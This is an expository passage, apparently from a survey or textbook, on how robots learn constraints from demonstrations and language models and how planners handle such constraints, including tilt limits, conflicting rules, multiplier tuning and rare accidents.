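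After many rounds, the algorithm keeps the goals and constraints that came up most often. For a new pipe, a planner then takes each goal in turn and finds a short, smooth path to it that satisfies that subtask's constraints.

In the main test, every method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe. The table shows how many of 100 simulated attempts succeeded. Each attempt started from a different random pose. Methods with two figures were run both with settings that produced few subtasks and with settings that produced many.

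| Method | Straight pipe | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subtasks with goals only | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Subtasks with goals and constraints | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 97, 98 | 95, 98 |

Using goals alone failed on every new pipe, because a series of points learned on a straight pipe does not follow a curve. The constraint "stay on the centre line" applies to a pipe of any shape. A real robot arm also moved a clamp along a pipe with several bends and put a screwdriver into a hole, but Park and colleagues give no success rates for these trials.

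The method worked largely because of its features, which the researchers chose by hand. These were progress along the pipe, distance from its centre line and the angle between clamp and pipe, which mean the same thing on every pipe. If the researchers had used the clamp's height above the table instead, the learned constraint would have failed at the first upward bend. They also set $\zeta$ by trying values and keeping the one that best reproduced the demonstrations, so the method does not solve the problem of finding a threshold.

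### Rules about order

Under the rule "wash the carrot before cutting it", whether the robot may cut depends on what it did earlier, not on how the knife and carrot are currently arranged. The designers could record in the state whether each vegetable is clean, but ten vegetables already give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. A learner that doesn't know the rule also doesn't know which past events to record.

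In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) learn rules about whole trajectories. A *Boolean specification* is a set of permitted trajectories, so a trajectory scores 1 if it is in the set and 0 otherwise. A designer can combine two specifications by requiring the robot to satisfy both, without having to weigh one against the other.

In one example, a robot on a grid has to reach a charger without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. The robot already knows about the charger and the lava, and has to learn the drying rule from five demonstrations.

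For each candidate rule, the learner compares the fraction $p$ of demonstrations that obey it with the probability $q$ that a robot moving at random would obey it. Rules with $p$ below $q$ are out. For the rest, the probability of the rule after $n$ demonstrations is roughly proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(n\Big[p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\Big]\Big).$$

If every demonstration obeys the rule, its score is $(1/q)^n$, where $q$ is the chance that a random robot would obey it and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With five demonstrations, a rule that a random robot would obey half the time scores $2^5=32$, and one that it would obey a tenth of the time scores $10^5=100{,}000$. Among rules that every demonstration obeys, the learner therefore favours those that are hardest to obey by accident.

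By this measure, the rule "follow one of these five paths exactly" would score even higher. The learner didn't choose it only because it wasn't among the 930 candidates, which the researchers had generated from the four tile colours and a few logical terms such as "always", "once" and "since". If the same demonstrations obey two rules and one rule implies the other, the stricter rule never scores lower. The learner could therefore skip most of the list, and it found the correct rule in about 95 seconds, computing $q$ 172 times.

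Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also used maximum-entropy IRL to learn an ordinary reward in a version of the grid without water. The reward led the robot safely to a charger, but when they removed one of the chargers, the same reward led the robot through the lava. A robot that satisfies the specification cannot cross lava on any map, because every trajectory through lava scores 0. However, the researchers used their method to learn only one new rule, in one small grid.

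Later work made the search faster and broader. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaced a calculation whose running time grew exponentially with the length of the task with one whose running time grows only polynomially. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) searched a far larger set of rules, written as automata, which keep track of the stage a task has reached. But these rules still used a few conditions that the researchers had defined in advance. For example, a robot cannot learn that washing a carrot comes before cutting it unless somebody gives it a way to detect that the carrot is clean.

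### Rules with exceptions

A driver who comes up behind a crash may have to cross a solid line to get past. If the demonstrations include a driver doing this, Scobee and Sastry's method drops the rule against crossing solid lines, because it never keeps a constraint that a demonstration breaks. If they don't, the method may learn the rule as absolute, and a car that obeys it will wait behind the crash.

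A limit on the average is not much better, since a car allowed to spend 1% of its time across the line could use that time for overtaking. A penalty would allow the exception, as it did with the burning pan, but it would also allow crossing when the passenger is in enough of a hurry.

A specification can include the exception by requiring that the car's own lane be blocked whenever the car is across the line. Suppose one of 20 recorded drivers crosses the line to pass a crash. A car driven at random would obey "never cross" half the time and the rule with the exception 55% of the time. The bracket in the formula above is then 0.495 for "never cross" and 0.598 for the rule with the exception, so the second rule is about eight times as probable after 20 recordings.

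If the learner has no feature for a blocked lane, it will infer that drivers must never cross the line and treat a driver who crossed it to pass a crash as having made a mistake. It would need another feature and another recording to learn that drivers may cross when a police officer waves them across.

### When the demonstrator's motives are also uncertain

To infer a rule from a detour, a learner needs some idea of what the person wanted. Chou and colleagues study how much a learner can infer when it knows less about this. Their learner assumes that each demonstrated trajectory is *locally optimal*, meaning that no small change would have improved it, even if it wasn't the best possible trajectory. It looks for constraints under which every demonstration passes the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker test, which Englert and colleagues used to learn costs.

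Suppose two people walk round the same side of a flower bed, and both paths touch its edge. If a learner assumes they took the shortest permitted route, it can conclude that any shorter route is blocked. Chou and colleagues' learner assumes only that the paths are locally optimal, so an infinitely thin fence along the edge would also explain them, because neither walker could have cut the corner slightly without hitting the fence, and neither may have thought of going round its other side. The learner therefore can't mark any area as certainly forbidden.

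In another example, two thin fences would explain the demonstrations, but the learner recovers the whole obstacle because the researchers restricted its search to a box.

Chou and colleagues then made the cost uncertain as well. In one version, the cost had 20 unknown weights, all positive, so the demonstrator must have disliked long paths, and the learner recovered the obstacle exactly. The other version had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative. The demonstrator might therefore have preferred long paths, which would explain the detour without any obstacle, so the learner could not classify any place as safe or unsafe. The number of unknown weights mattered less than whether any possible cost could explain the detour without an obstacle.

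In *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024) try to estimate the person's cost function before looking for constraints. An obstacle affects a path only where the path touches it, so the rest of the path should reflect the person's preferences. The method cuts each demonstration into overlapping three-point pieces, estimates the cost weights for each, and sets aside the pieces with unusual weights. It then estimates one cost function from the remaining pieces and looks for obstacles that explain the whole path under that cost.

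The researchers used eight simulated scenarios to compare this method with guessing the cost by hand. The weights on the moving object's position and velocity add up to 1. To imitate a bad guess, the researchers raised one weight slightly and lowered another by the same amount. In the table, "overlap" is the area shared by the real and learned obstacles, divided by the total area they cover.

| Error in each of the two weights | Scenarios solved within ten minutes | Average overlap |
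|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 6 of 8 | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 3 of 8 | 0.49 |
| 0.010 | 3 of 8 | 0.24 |
| 0.020 | 1 of 8 | 0.24 |
| Cost learned from the demonstrations | 8 of 8 | 0.99 |

Any method that infers rules from a cost that designers wrote down may get those rules wrong, because designers can't guess a person's priorities precisely. But the simulated demonstrations were optimal, which probably made the cost unusually easy to learn.

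In a test with a real robot arm, a person guided the arm to drop a ball from a cup into a bucket, and the method set aside many pieces of the demonstrations only because the person had moved inefficiently there. It still found the right constraint, partly because several demonstrations left it enough usable pieces. The method would have no usable pieces if someone slid a box along a wall from start to finish, because no part of that path shows what the person would do without the wall.

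Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DEMONSTRATE*, avoid the problem by collecting two sets of demonstrations, one in which the unsafe region affects the movement and one in which it doesn't. They learn the cost from the unaffected movements and then the constraint from the others. They admit this is cumbersome. It also requires the designers to know where the constraint applies before the robot has learned it.

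### Letting a model write the constraint

A model trained on a great deal of human writing may already know that a full teapot should stay upright, so it could supply rules that the owner would never think to mention. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReKep*, tested an early system of this kind on real robots:

1. A vision model marks numbered points on the objects in a camera image, such as a teapot's handle and spout.
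2. GPT-4o, a model that accepts both images and text, receives the marked image and an instruction such as "pour the tea". It divides the task into stages and writes the constraints for each stage as short computer functions of the points' positions.
3. A solver finds a movement that keeps each function at or below zero, and updates it about ten times a second as the points move.

In the tea-pouring task, one constraint requires the gripper to reach the handle. Others require the spout to end up above the cup and the pot to stay upright on the way there, and the last sets the pouring angle. The constraints thus define both the task and the rules for doing it, and each applies only during its own stage. Unlike Park and colleagues' method, this method needs no demonstration.

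Over seven tasks with ten trials each, the robots succeeded in 44.3% of trials with constraints written by GPT-4o and in 68.6% with constraints written by people. When the researchers moved the objects during three of the tasks, the rates were 26.7% and 46.7%. The samples are small, and models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may do better. But the results separate the difficulty of writing constraints from the difficulty of carrying them out. In the first comparison, 39 trials failed with GPT-4o's constraints and 22 failed with human-written ones.

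The largest source of errors was losing track of points hidden from the camera. Specification errors were also common. The vision model sometimes failed to mark a point that the task needed, and GPT-4o sometimes referred to the wrong point. GPT-4o also occasionally left out steps that the operator expected when it planned how to fold clothes, but Huang and colleagues point out that people differ in how they want their clothes folded.

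DEMONSTRATE has the language model write less, using it only to split a command into subtasks, such as moving the gripper to a point 5 cm to the right of an object. The system converts each subtask's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a neural network trained on demonstrations turns those numbers into cost weights. This is a version of the design in which each task has its own objective but all tasks share the same constraints. The designers still choose the form of the costs and constraints, for example by requiring forbidden regions to have flat or elliptical boundaries.

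The table compares DEMONSTRATE with NARRATE, an earlier system in which a language model writes the costs and constraints itself. Each value comes from 50 simulated runs.

| Task | NARRATE: success | DEMONSTRATE: success | DEMONSTRATE: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 92% | 88% | 0% |
| Lay out an L | 58% | 60% | 8% |
| Build a pyramid | 76% | 80% | 10% |
| Wipe a pan | 62% | 94% | 4% |

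The only large difference between NARRATE and DEMONSTRATE is in wiping the pan, where NARRATE failed to split the command into workable subtasks in 34% of runs, compared with 2% for DEMONSTRATE. Better constraints do not explain the difference, since both had collisions in 4% of those runs.

DEMONSTRATE also rejects subtasks that differ too much from the demonstrated ones. After training on sideways movements of 4 to 12 cm, the robot opened a drawer by 5.8 cm when asked for 5 cm and by 8.9 cm when asked for 10 cm. It rejected a request for 15 cm. Rejecting such requests is safer than extrapolating, but it depends on a similarity threshold that the designers set by hand.

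Research in 2026 still divides the work between language models and more formal methods. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, describes how OmniManip turns a model's description of a scene into spatial constraints, while KUDA turns it into costs. Designers therefore still have to choose between costs and constraints when a model writes them.

*PLanAR* (2026) reports that models still have difficulty reasoning about the conditions for an action in ordinary language alone. Its method has the model use a planning language in which each action lists what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. For example, "cut" could require a clean carrot, and "wash" could produce one. This puts the steps in the right order, but only if a person or model has listed cleanliness as a requirement.

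An instruction can also be clear to a person but not fit the format a planner uses. If the owner says "put the cup to the left or the right of the plate", the permitted places form two separate regions. *CompCPZ* (2026) shows that a system that returns only one connected region cannot cover both without permitting places the instruction rules out, such as the plate itself. Its method translates the instruction into several regions and combines them.

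Designers can also have a program check what the model writes. The program in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) rejects badly formed commands, then tests whether the arm can make each planned movement without a collision. The robot picked up and placed an object successfully in 90% of attempts. On the hardest task it succeeded in 60%, compared with 10% for a fixed script.

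These systems move part of the difficulty from the designers to the model and to the software that identifies what is in the scene. This can be an improvement, because correcting a written constraint is easier than inventing one, and an owner can read "keep the pot upright" more easily than the weights of a neural network. But a missing constraint is harder to notice. If the model omits the requirement that the teapot stay upright, the solver can find a path that satisfies every written constraint, avoids every obstacle and stays within the arm's reach, but still spills the tea.

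## When constraints are hard to plan with

Adding the missing rule that the teapot must stay upright leaves the planner far fewer movements to choose from. If the pot's orientation is chosen uniformly at random, the chance that its axis lies within an angle $\theta$ of vertical is $(1-\cos\theta)/2$. This is about 1.7% for 15 degrees, 0.008% for 1 degree, and zero if the axis must be exactly vertical.

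These small numbers matter because many planners for robot arms work by trial and error. *Sampling-Based Methods for Motion Planning with Constraints* (Kingston, Moll and Kavraki, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The planner draws random sets of joint angles, discards those that put the arm in a collision, and links neighbouring sets from the rest until they connect the start to the goal. If it also discards those that tilt the pot, it needs about 60 random orientations to find one within 15 degrees of vertical and about 13,000 to find one within 1 degree, and it will never find one that is exactly vertical.

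### Getting onto a thin set

A constraint that fixes a quantity at a given value removes a dimension from the set of permitted postures. The remaining set has no volume, so a randomly chosen posture will not fall in it. Connecting permitted postures is also a problem. If an arm holding a pot moves each joint steadily from one posture that keeps the pot upright to another, it usually tilts the pot on the way.

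The standard remedy is *projection*, which moves a random posture onto the permitted set instead of discarding it. Take a flat arm with three joints, whose hand holds the pot upright when the joint angles add up to 90 degrees. A random posture of 20, 50 and 50 degrees adds up to 120, which is 30 too many. The smallest correction takes 10 degrees off each joint and gives 10, 40 and 40. In general, the planner repeats the step

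$$q\leftarrow q-A^{\dagger}\Delta x,$$

where $q$ lists the joint angles and $\Delta x$ measures how far the hand is from a permitted pose. $A$ is the matrix that converts joint movements into hand movements, as in the null-space method. One step is enough for the flat arm, but most constraints are curved and need several.

To use projection, a planner must measure how badly a posture breaks the rule. *Task Space Regions* (Berenson, Srinivasa and Kuffner, 2011) provides a simple format for this. A *task space region* specifies where the region is, how the hand holds the object, and lower and upper limits for each of the six numbers that describe the object's pose. For the teapot, the tilt limits about both horizontal axes are zero, but the pot may turn freely about its vertical axis and be anywhere above the table. The distance to the region combines the amounts by which the six numbers exceed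 their limits. By default, one radian counts as much as one metre, but this weighting is harmless because it does not affect which poses have a distance of zero.

Opening a door requires a chain of these regions, because the handle's position depends on how far the door has opened. The first region lets the door turn on its hinge, and the second lets the hand turn around the handle. The planner treats the chain as an imaginary second arm, fixed at the hinge, whose tip the real hand has to follow. Some constraints still don't fit the format, such as Kingston and colleagues' example of driving a screw, where turning and moving forwards have to stay in proportion.

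Berenson and colleagues' planner, CBiRRT2, grows one tree of permitted postures from the start and another from the goal:

1. Draw a random posture, which need not obey the rule, and find the nearest posture in the first tree.
2. Take a small step from there towards the random posture, project the result back onto the permitted set, and check it for collisions and loss of balance.
3. Repeat step 2 until a check fails or the arm stops getting closer.
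4. Grow the second tree towards the point that the first one reached. If they meet, join them into a path and shorten it. Otherwise swap the trees and start again.

The planner also occasionally adds a new goal posture drawn from the region of acceptable endings. If it drew the postures for the path in the same way, by picking permitted hand poses and working out the joint angles, two neighbouring hand poses might come with arm postures that are far apart. This is because an arm can usually hold its hand in one place with the elbow up or down.

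Berenson and colleagues prove that if a path exists, the planner's chance of finding one approaches 1 as it keeps running. The planner needed only three settings, which stayed the same for tasks from lifting heavy objects to opening doors.

Kingston and colleagues place projection among five families of methods. The simplest is *relaxation*, which widens the thin set of permitted postures by accepting small errors. Ordinary planners can then search the set, but they do so inefficiently because it is still narrow, and the arm's controller has to compensate for the errors when the arm moves. Two other families approximate the permitted set with flat patches. One computes a patch around a known permitted posture and looks for others on it, and the other keeps the patches and joins them into an *atlas*. The last family describes the robot in new coordinates in which every value satisfies the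 constraint, but such coordinates exist only for some constraints. *Exploring Implicit Spaces for Constrained Sampling-Based Planning* (2019), by the same researchers, separates the choice of planner from the choice of method for meeting the constraint, so that designers can combine them freely.

Another type of planner starts with a complete trajectory and improves it, treating obstacles and other rules as penalties. Kingston and colleagues report that these penalties are hard to tune for robots with many joints, and that the resulting path may go straight through a thin obstacle. Only a short stretch of the path lies inside the obstacle, so a moderate penalty may add less to the total the planner is minimizing than a detour would.

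### Rules that leave no plan

Rules that are each reasonable may be impossible to obey together. For example, a person standing against the wall of a corridor might leave 110 cm free. A robot 60 cm wide has to keep 40 cm from people and 20 cm from walls. It could get past under either rule alone, but it needs 120 cm to obey both.

Scobee and Sastry's procedure for deleting actions that lead to dead ends can detect some conflicts on a small map where each action has only one possible outcome. If it deletes every action from the starting state, no behaviour obeys the rules for the whole task. In the corridor, the robot can still wait, so the procedure does not detect a conflict even though waiting delivers nothing.

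Uncertain outcomes make dead ends harder to handle. Suppose that lifting a pan has a 10% chance of a slip that leads to a state with no permitted action. Scobee and Sastry suggest setting this chance to zero and scaling up the other outcomes so they add up to 1. This adjustment is for interpreting demonstrations, because people who select recordings of safe behaviour leave out the ones in which the pan slipped. Scobee and Sastry warn that the adjusted probabilities do not describe the real system, so a robot that used them for planning would plan as if pans never slip.

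Most sampling-based planners cannot detect that a problem has no solution. CBiRRT2 searches until its time runs out and then returns nothing, which could mean that the rules conflict or that the planner needed more time. The owner should change the rules in the first case but not in the second.

The car that stopped before the intersection in Lindner and colleagues' simulations is probably an example of the second case. CoCoRL always permits the demonstrated policies, so the permitted set is never empty as long as cars behave as they did in the demonstrations. But the planner uses random exploration to find a first permitted policy, and it can miss a small set. Lindner and colleagues also suspect that the search caused the problem.

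Stopping is a good fallback for a car that has not entered an intersection, but not for a car in the middle of one or a robot holding a pan of hot oil over a child's head. Designers therefore need a fallback that is safe from every state the agent may reach, or the agent must avoid states that have no safe fallback.

### Paying to break a rule

Engineers often deal with conflicts by letting the planner exceed a limit at a price. They add a *slack variable* $s$, the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit, and charge $w$ for each unit:

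$$\max_{\pi,\;s\ge0}\;G_r(\pi)-ws\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\xi+s.$$

This problem always has a solution, because a large enough $s$ permits any violation. The corridor is 10 cm too narrow for the robot to keep both clearances. If the penalty is 1 point per missing centimetre for walls and 5 for people, the robot keeps the full 40 cm from the person and passes 10 cm from the wall, for a total of 10 points.

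But whether it passes at all now depends on the reward. A delivery worth 8 points is not worth the price, so the robot waits. If another designer scores the same delivery at 80 points, the robot squeezes through. The best choice of $s$ is the excess over the limit, if there is any, so the problem is the same as

$$\max_\pi\;G_r(\pi)-w\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi)-\xi\big),$$

which has no constraint left, only a penalty with a fixed weight.

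On the flower-bed map, applying this to each trip gives the earlier cost function that penalized only beds after the first, and it has the same weakness. If the task's reward is high enough, the robot breaks a rule it could have kept. A very large penalty prevents this in most tasks, but then the robot also refuses to squeeze past anyone, which the slack was meant to allow.

The designers could keep the reward out of the decision by planning in two stages. The planner first finds the smallest excess that any plan needs, then maximises the reward among plans with that excess. This works however the rewards are scaled. But the robot in the corridor can keep the excess at zero by waiting, so it will wait for ever unless reaching the other end is also a constraint. If the designers add that constraint, they have to rank reaching the end, distance from the wall and distance from the person by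 importance. Robot controllers have long used such rankings, but Berenson and colleagues point out that the ranking can determine whether these controllers succeed, and that it is often unclear which constraint should come first.

When rules conflict, there may be no policy that gets the cost below the threshold. A planner that adjusts a multiplier on the cost then keeps raising the multiplier without limit, and the task reward eventually has almost no influence on what the robot does.

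### Multipliers that overshoot

Even when the rules are compatible, the multiplier may take a long time to settle. In the table-clearing example, the robot should carry the tall stack in half of all meals, which breaks 0.05 plates per meal, and the correct multiplier is 20 per broken plate. Real learning algorithms change the policy gradually. Suppose that in each round, the share of meals with a tall stack rises by 10 percentage points for each unit the multiplier is below 20, and falls by 10 for each unit above. After each round, the planner raises the multiplier by 0.1 for each percentage point the share is above 50%, and lowers it by 0.1 for each point below.

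| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per plate | 20 | 22 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Tall stacks | 70% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

In round 2 the robot breaks exactly as many plates as the owner allows, but the penalty is still 22 because it broke too many earlier. The share therefore keeps falling, to 30%. By the time the penalty has come down, the robot is too careful, so the penalty drops too far and the share rises again. This cycle repeats forever.

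The average share over the cycle is 50%, which is why the procedure in the first section returns a mixture of all the policies, not just the last. But a designer who stops training in round 6 and keeps that policy gets a robot that breaks 40% more plates than the limit allows. If the robot learns in a real kitchen, it also breaks plates while training, during every bad round.

A thermostat that only added up past errors would overshoot in the same way, and engineers have a standard cure, the *PID controller*. Kim and colleagues used a version for multipliers that Stooke and colleagues introduced in 2020. If $e_i$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold in round $i$, the basic form is

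$$\lambda_{i+1}=\Big[K_I\sum_{j\le i}e_j+K_P\,e_i+K_D\,(e_i-e_{i-1})\Big]^+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. The first term is the ordinary update. The second responds to the present error, so it disappears as soon as the cost is back at the threshold. The third responds to the direction of change and raises the price while the cost is still climbing, before it has gone far over the limit.

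In the example, adding only the second term, at 0.05 points for each percentage point of error, makes the shares 70, 40, 35, 48, 56, 54 and 49% from round 1 onwards. The swings die out and the price settles at 20.

Kim and colleagues chose this method because it is simpler than several other ways of stabilising constrained learning, but designers must choose three settings instead of one. They acknowledge that planning with constraints also still takes more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning, and their method solves a constrained planning problem for each task in every round. To save time, they first train each policy to imitate the demonstrations.

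### Rare accidents

A robot that breaks a stack of 20 plates once in 400 meals has the same average breakage, 0.05 plates per meal, as one that breaks a single plate once in 20 meals. A limit on expected cost treats the two robots as equally good, though most owners would not.

Planners also have to estimate the expected cost from trials, and rare accidents seldom appear in them. If the stack had 40 plates, the robot would break an average of 0.1 per meal, twice the limit. Yet the chance of no accident in 100 test meals is $(399/400)^{100}$, or about 78%. The planner would usually measure a cost of zero and lower the multiplier, making the robot less careful.

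A limit on every single meal would rule out both robots. A compromise is to limit the average over the worst cases, which is known as *conditional value at risk*. In its worst 1% of meals, the robot that chips single plates breaks one plate per meal. The robot that drops stacks of 20 does so in one of every four of its worst meals, so it breaks five plates per meal on average. A limit of two plates per meal on this average would permit the first robot and forbid the second. The planner needs more trials to use such a limit, because only one trial in a hundred provides data on the worst 1%.

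### Planning around a rule that is only partly known

A few demonstrations may show that the robot should avoid part of the floor near the sink without showing how far that area extends. If the robot treats every doubtful place as forbidden, it may have no way to reach the sink, but if it treats them all as safe, it may walk onto the slippery tiles.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), Chou, Ozay and Berenson have the robot track every constraint that could explain the demonstrations it has seen. As in their other work, a constraint counts as possible if every demonstration is locally optimal under it, and the forbidden areas are boxes whose edges the robot has to learn.

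The first step is to find all the possible edges of the constraint instead of a single good fit. An optimiser finds the largest range of values in which every combination explains the demonstrations, sets it aside, and repeats the search on what remains until nothing is left. Chou and colleagues prove that for constraints made of boxes, this ends after a finite number of rounds and finds every possible constraint. The robot then places a probability distribution over these constraints, which is uniform in their experiments.

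For example, if the far edge of the slippery patch is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 5 metres from the wall, a path at 4.5 metres is safe with a probability of 75%. The planner can use such probabilities to find the lowest-cost path that is safe with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, where the designers choose $\epsilon$. It can also find the safest path regardless of cost, or minimise the cost divided by the probability of safety. Under this last option, if the path at 4.5 metres has a cost of 6 and a certainly safe detour has a cost of 10, the ratios are $6/0.75=8$ and $10$, so the robot tries the shorter path.

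When the robot compares ratios, its choice does not depend on the scale of the task's cost. If both costs are ten times as high, the ratios are 80 and 100 and the robot makes the same choice, whereas a fixed penalty for risk would need adjusting. However, this version of the planner works only for fairly simple robots and constraints. For harder problems, Chou and colleagues sample possible constraints and search a network of paths, scoring each path by its cost minus $\beta$ times its probability of being safe. The designers must therefore again choose a weight, $\beta$, that suits the scale of the cost.

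The robot's sensors provide new evidence as it moves. If it reaches 4 metres and finds the floor dry, it discards every constraint that forbids that spot and plans again. In the simpler problems, the planner can prepare for this by working out alternatives for the points where its path crosses ground that might be forbidden.

The exact version of the planner guarantees that its path is safe with at least the required probability, though another path that meets this requirement may have a lower cost. The probability is relative to the robot's belief, so it is only as good as the assumptions that the forbidden area consists of a given number of boxes, that the demonstrators were locally optimal, and that all the remaining possibilities are equally likely. The sampled version of the planner does not guarantee this level of safety.

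The first experiment modeled a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, carrying a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. From one demonstration, the planner learned which levels of motor effort were certainly safe and that slightly higher levels might not be. It had too little time to reach the goal while obeying every possible constraint, so it risked the extra effort to fly over the obstacle, with alternatives ready in case that effort was too high. In tests with constraints drawn at random from the planner's belief about them, it averaged 0.54 violations, compared with 1.30 for a planner that sampled possible constraints and enforced as many as it could, and 9.10 for one that avoided only places known to be forbidden.

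In a maze with five partly known obstacles, the quadrotor could sense up to two metres away. Because it could not stop at once, the planner avoided states from which a collision would be inevitable under a simplified model of its flight. The average cost was 1.28 for the new method, 6.29 for an earlier method that took only paths certain to be safe, and 5.51 for an optimistic planner that explored likely dead ends. In both quadrotor tests, the belief was correct by design because the true constraints came from it, which favours a method that relies on the belief.

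The belief was wrong in the experiment with a seven-joint arm, which had to move from below a shelf to above it. The arm hit a box that none of the demonstrations had revealed. Its sensors detected only that some part of the hand had touched something. The method determined that no single box could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, added a second box to its model, and planned a wider path. The arm's joints moved through 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24 for the same planner without demonstrations or the box model, and 143.31 for an optimistic planner that repeatedly hit the shelf. These figures are for one task, and each round of planning took 5 to 20 minutes.

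A robot arm can acceptably find the edge of a shelf by touching it, but it must not use contact to find out how close a knife may come to a person's hand. The version of the planner that minimises the expected number of violations counts both kinds of contact equally.
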